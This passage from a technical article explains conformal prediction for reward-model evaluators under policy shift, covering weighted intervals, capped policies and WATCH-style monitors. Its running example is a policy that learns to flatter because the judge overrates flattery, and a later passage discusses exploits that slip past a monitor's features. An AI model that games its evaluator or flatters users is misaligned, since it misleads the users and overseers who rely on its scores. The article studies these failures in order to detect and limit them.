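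Suppose the calibration set contains 79 plain answers with errors of 0.05, 19 long ones with errors of 0.10 and one flattering answer with an error of 0.50. Without weights, the 90% interval is ±0.10. The flattering policy from the second section gives 30% plain, 50% long and 20% flattering answers, so this interval would contain the label only 80% of the time. Its density ratios of 0.375, 2.63 and 20 change the intervals as follows:

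| New answer | Weight on plain answers | Weight on long answers | Weight on the flattering answer | Weight on an infinite error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without density ratios | 79% | 19% | 1% | 1% | ±0.10 |
| Plain | 29.6% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 0.4% | ±0.50 |
| Long | 29.0% | 48.9% | 19.6% | 2.6% | ±0.50 |
| Flattering | 24.8% | 41.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% | Infinite |

The one labelled flattering answer now carries about a fifth of the weight, which makes the interval for plain and long answers five times as wide. For a new flattering answer, the known errors carry only 83% of the weight, so no finite interval can guarantee 90% coverage.

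A 90% interval is finite only if the weights of the calibration answers add up to at least nine times the weight of the new answer. The calibration weights average about one, so a new answer with a weight of 20 requires about 180 labels from the old source. If half of the calibration labels come from the target policy instead, no weight can exceed 2, and about 18 labels in total are enough. An infinite interval therefore indicates that the developer needs more labels on answers like the new one.

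Only the density ratios determine whether an interval is infinite, so an infinite interval is not a sign that the evaluator is wrong about the answers involved. A wide but finite interval does reflect measured errors. Refitting the evaluator may narrow it if the evaluator makes large mistakes on the answers that now matter, but probably won't if the experts disagree with each other about those answers.

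Tibshirani and colleagues tested the weights on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. They shifted the test inputs with an exponential tilt, the same form that training ideally gives a policy. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by exact density ratios raised coverage to 90.8%, and weighting by ratios estimated with a classifier raised it to 91.0%. Coverage varied more between random splits than it had without the shift, which the smaller effective sample size fully explained. Although this was an easy case with only five input variables, one of the two classifiers sometimes assigned a 100% probability that a point came from the shifted data. That implies an infinite ratio, so the researchers had to cap the classifier's probabilities at 99%.

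### When the model chooses its next inputs

In the airfoil test, the labels had no influence on the shift. A policy trained on a reward model moves in a direction that the labels helped to choose. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift and define it in three steps:

1. Labelled data arrive independently from one distribution.
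2. Those data determine a new distribution of inputs, usually through a model fitted to them.
3. The next input comes from the new distribution, and its label depends on it in the same way as before.

In their protein design example, an engineer measures some proteins, fits a model that predicts a useful property from a protein's sequence, and then makes sequences with high predicted values. This process doesn't change the property a given sequence has, so only the inputs shift.

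Weighted conformal prediction weights each of the n + 1 data points based on how likely it was to have been the new one. Feedback changes these weights because, if labelled point i had been the new one, the model would have trained on all the others, including the actual new point, and would have proposed different designs. The weight of point i is therefore the probability that this hypothetical model would propose it, divided by its probability in the original data.

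Suppose a measurement error makes one ordinary protein look excellent. The model then favours similar sequences, and the ordinary density ratio gives that protein a large weight. A model trained without the faulty measurement would favour that protein less, so the corrected weight is smaller. This may be why ordinary weights tended to give wider intervals than necessary in the protein experiments.

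The correction takes a lot of computation. The hypothetical model trains on the new protein's label, which is unknown, so the method has to try every plausible value. With 96 measurements and the 111 candidate values the researchers used, the correction would require more than 10,000 model fits. A shortcut for linear models reduces this to 97 fits.

Fannjiang and colleagues used fluorescent proteins from an earlier study that had measured all 8,192 combinations of 13 differences between two parent proteins, so every design had a known label. They fitted a linear model to 96, 192 or 384 measurements and sampled designs in proportion to exp(λ · predicted brightness). Across 2,000 trials per setting, coverage for blue fluorescence stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. The intervals widened as λ rose and narrowed with more data. At λ = 6 with 96 or 192 measurements, many spanned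 the whole range of brightness in the data, from 0.09 to 1.61.

The results were less favourable for red fluorescence. As λ rose above 2, the chance that the whole interval lay above a parent protein's brightness fell, but an engineer looking only at the predictions would have seen no reason to stop, because the designs' predicted brightness kept increasing.

A larger experiment used a neural network that predicted how well variants of a virus shell package their genetic payload. The researchers trained it on about 7.5 million measurements and kept 10,000 others for calibration. Coverage was very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7. Hardly any intervals were infinite for λ up to 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest a λ of 4 or 5 as an acceptable compromise between high predictions and certainty.

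Holding out calibration data also removes the need for the corrected weights. Once the model is fixed, the held-out data are independent of the designs, so ordinary density ratios are enough. This suits a reward model, which would be impractical to refit thousands of times for one interval. The developer must also keep the held-out labels away from the policy, since using them to choose a checkpoint or decide when to stop training reintroduces the feedback.

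### Capping the policy

*Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster and colleagues, deals with that last difficulty, in which the same labels help to choose a policy and to check it. The method leaves the evaluator alone and limits the policy. It needs an optimised policy, a safe policy whose failure rate is already acceptable, and labelled answers from the safe policy. The limited policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

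min(π_opt(a), c · π_safe(a)),

where c is a cap on the density ratio. A small c gives almost the safe policy and a large one gives the optimised policy. A KL penalty also keeps a policy near its starting point, but its weight has no direct connection to a failure rate, so developers have to find a suitable value by trial and error. Here the developer chooses the acceptable failure rate, and the labelled answers determine c.

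Take the base policy from the running example as the safe one, the flattering policy as the optimised one, and flattery as failure. At c = 2 the formula gives 0.30 for plain answers, 0.38 for long ones and 0.02 for flattering ones. These add up to 0.70, so after rescaling the policy flatters in 2.9% of its answers instead of 20%. (Rescaling also raises the largest density ratio from 2 to 2 / 0.70 = 2.9, so the final policy can exceed the nominal cap.)

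#### How the labels set the cap

The method tries values of c in increasing order. For each value, it estimates the failure rate by reweighting the safe policy's labelled answers and adding one hypothetical failure with the largest possible weight. It stops just before the estimate exceeds the acceptable rate.

With the 99 calibration answers above and an acceptable failure rate of 5%, c is 1.6 and the policy flatters 2.5% of the time. With 990 answers in the same proportions, c rises to 3.8 and the policy flatters 4.5% of the time. So more labels allow the policy to move further at the same acceptable failure rate.

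The imaginary answer limits the policy even if no labelled answer is a failure. For n labels and an acceptable rate α, the final policy's largest density ratio can be at most about nα / (1 − α). With 1,000 labels and a rate of 5%, this limit is 53, which keeps the KL divergence below 4.0 nats. With 10,000 labels at the same rate, the KL limit is 6.3 nats. Many of the language-model policies in earlier sections moved tens of nats from their starting points, so one application of the method would keep them much closer. A policy can move further in stages, because labelled answers from each limited policy can be added to the calibration data for the next round.

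Limiting the largest density ratio controls rare exploits better than limiting KL, which constrains only an average. Suppose the safe policy produces an undiscovered exploit once in 10,000 answers. If the largest density ratio is 53, the exploit can make up at most about 0.5% of the new policy's answers. Under a KL limit of 4.0 nats, it could make up about half of them.

Using the limited policy requires no retraining. The developer draws an answer from the optimised policy and keeps it with probability

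min(1, c · π_safe(a) / π_opt(a)).

At c = 1.6, this keeps every plain answer, 59% of long ones and 8% of flattering ones, and takes 1.6 draws on average per accepted answer. When c is small, drawing from the safe policy and rejecting some of its answers is usually more efficient.

Prinster and colleagues prove that, for failure rates, the expected rate is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much c would change, relative to its size, if a different answer took the place of one in the calibration set. With few labels, ε can be large. In the example, swapping the only flattering answer for a plain one raises c from 1.6 to 4.2. The policy would then flatter 5.0% of the time, which is still acceptable, but the formal guarantee allows much worse. The proof also assumes that the distribution of prompts does not change and that the weights are exact, whereas the experiments approximate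 them.

#### Three experiments

The medical experiment tests a related method that chooses a threshold instead of capping a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered about 4,850 medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The method drops claims whose confidence is below the threshold and aims to limit the share of false claims among those that remain. A stricter threshold can raise this share. If the most confident of four claims is the only false one, keeping just that claim raises the share from 25% to 100%. Standard conformal risk control does not account for this, so the method starts at the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step. For 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the limit. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. The calibration and test questions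 came from random splits, so there was no shift to correct.

The second experiment does use the cap. A program chose which records to label next from three datasets, which covered a robot arm, airfoil noise and medical expenditure. It favored records its model was least certain about, which were also more likely to violate an artificial constraint. With the acceptable violation rate set at 20%, the cap controlled violations while the model's prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without a cap.

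The third experiment is the closest to training a policy against a score. Pythia-14M, a very small language model, proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulation of biological sequence design, and direct preference optimisation updated it over 20 rounds. Some pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible. Without a cap on the share of infeasible sequences, that share quickly rose above 80%. With caps above 60%, policies found slightly better sequences than the uncapped one, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations. Those caps are very loose, so the result doesn't imply that a strict cap would also improve optimisation.

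A further test in the appendix compares the cap with ordinary tuning. At a limit of 40%, a standard constrained optimiser exceeded the limit at all three temperature settings tested. The capped version stayed well below it and did about as well or better on the objective.

None of these experiments limits a reward model's errors. A developer could try to do so by counting an answer as a failure if the evaluator's score exceeds the expert's grade by more than, say, 0.2. The cap would then control how often the policy gives overrated answers, and the first round would need labels only on the safe policy's answers.

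### Monitoring over time

After deployment, users' prompts and the experts' standards can change even if the policy does not. If nothing has changed, a developer who repeats the mean-residual test every week at a 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks, and a 93% chance in a year. The developer can correct for this by making each test stricter, but only if they know in advance how many tests there will be.

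*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older solution that treats monitoring as a betting game. For each new labelled example, the monitor computes p, the share of known errors larger than the new error. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each p before seeing it. A bet on small values, which correspond to large errors, multiplies the money by 1.5 − p.

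When p is evenly spread, the average multiplier is one, so the game is fair. Mathematicians call the gambler's wealth in a fair game a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this wealth ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%, since a larger chance would make the average wealth exceed one. The developer can therefore check after every label and raise an alarm at 100 units.

How quickly the alarm comes depends on the size of the change. If every new error is above the old median and p is evenly spread between zero and a half, this bet takes about 21 labels to reach 100. If only 60% of new errors are above the median, it takes about 650. (The actual method moves its money between bets on small values, bets on large values and no bet.)

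#### Which changes call for retraining?

A monitor of this kind also detects harmless changes, so WATCH adds a second martingale that monitors only the inputs and needs no labels. Once this input monitor detects a shift, a classifier starts to estimate density ratios, and the main monitor compares each new error with the reweighted calibration errors. Suppose users now ask harder questions, on which the evaluator has always made larger errors. The reweighted errors are larger too, so the new ones no longer look unusual. The combination of alarms suggests a cause:

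| Input monitor | Main monitor, on errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No detectable change |
| Alarm | No alarm | A covariate shift that reweighting can absorb |
| Alarm | Alarm | A covariate shift too extreme for reweighting, so the model needs retraining |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift, so the model needs retraining on new labels |

On medical expenditure data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift after 500 of 3,000 test points. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though interval coverage had improved, while the weighted version narrowed its intervals and raised no alarm. On images, the weighted monitor raised no alarm for light and moderate changes in brightness, but it did when the corruption was severe and only 30% of the images were clean.

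WATCH detected concept shifts after 116, 190 and 173 examples on three datasets, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for a method that tracks missed intervals directly. Both methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. Under a weaker guarantee, which controls only the average time between false alarms, WATCH's advantage was much smaller. It took 102, 156 and 143 examples, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for the best alternative.

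An evaluator may need refitting even when reweighting can correct for the shift. The flattering policy in the running example causes such a shift. If the calibration set contained enough flattering answers and the density ratios were accurate, the main monitor would raise no alarm, because the calibration set would already include the judge's large errors on those answers. The intervals would remain valid, but further training on the judge's scores would still reward flattery.

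The theory also fits a finished policy better than one in training, because it assumes that the inputs settle into one new distribution, and a policy in training keeps changing. The experiments used tabular and image data, and Prinster and colleagues leave language models and agents to future work.

### Density ratios for text

Reweighting is harder for long answers because their density ratios can be very large. For an answer with a ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, a finite 90% interval requires calibration weights that add up to almost 200,000. When the policies' probabilities are unavailable, a classifier must estimate the ratios, and Prinster and colleagues point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that estimation errors invalidate the guarantees. Their method avoids this estimation if both policies' probabilities are known, but the cap must still be strict enough to keep the weights manageable.

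The remedy in *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, as the second section mentioned, is to compute the weights only from features that explain the judge's errors. The method, called Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI), collects these features in a structured state Z. Tibshirani and colleagues had suggested a similar simplification in 2019. If the shift changes how often each Z occurs but not which answers a occur at a given Z, then

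p_new(z, a) / p_old(z, a) = [p_new(z) · p(a | z)] / [p_old(z) · p(a | z)] = p_new(z) / p_old(z),

and everything about the answer except Z cancels. For valid intervals, a weaker condition is enough. Answers with the same Z must have the same distribution of errors under both policies, even if their wording differs.

Z can leave out irrelevant changes, such as the "Certainly!" greeting from the second section. If Z records only whether an answer is flattering, the ratio is 20 for flattering answers and 0.81 for the rest. About 180 labels then give finite intervals for answers of any length.

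The paper proves that RoWCI recovers the target coverage under shifts in Z. Its experiments changed the model, the policy that wrote the answers or the topic, and RoWCI's coverage was closer to the target and more stable than that of other calibration methods. *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses RoWCI during reinforcement learning to build reward intervals for the policy's unlabelled answers and to account for the shift that policy updates cause.

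The remaining difficulty is choosing a Z that includes whatever the policy will exploit. If the policy finds a trick that Z does not record, answers with the same Z will have larger errors, and the intervals will become too narrow while the weights stay the same. A monitor like WATCH could detect this from the errors, but it would need labels on the new policy's answers. If its input monitor also used only Z, the change would wrongly look like concept shift.
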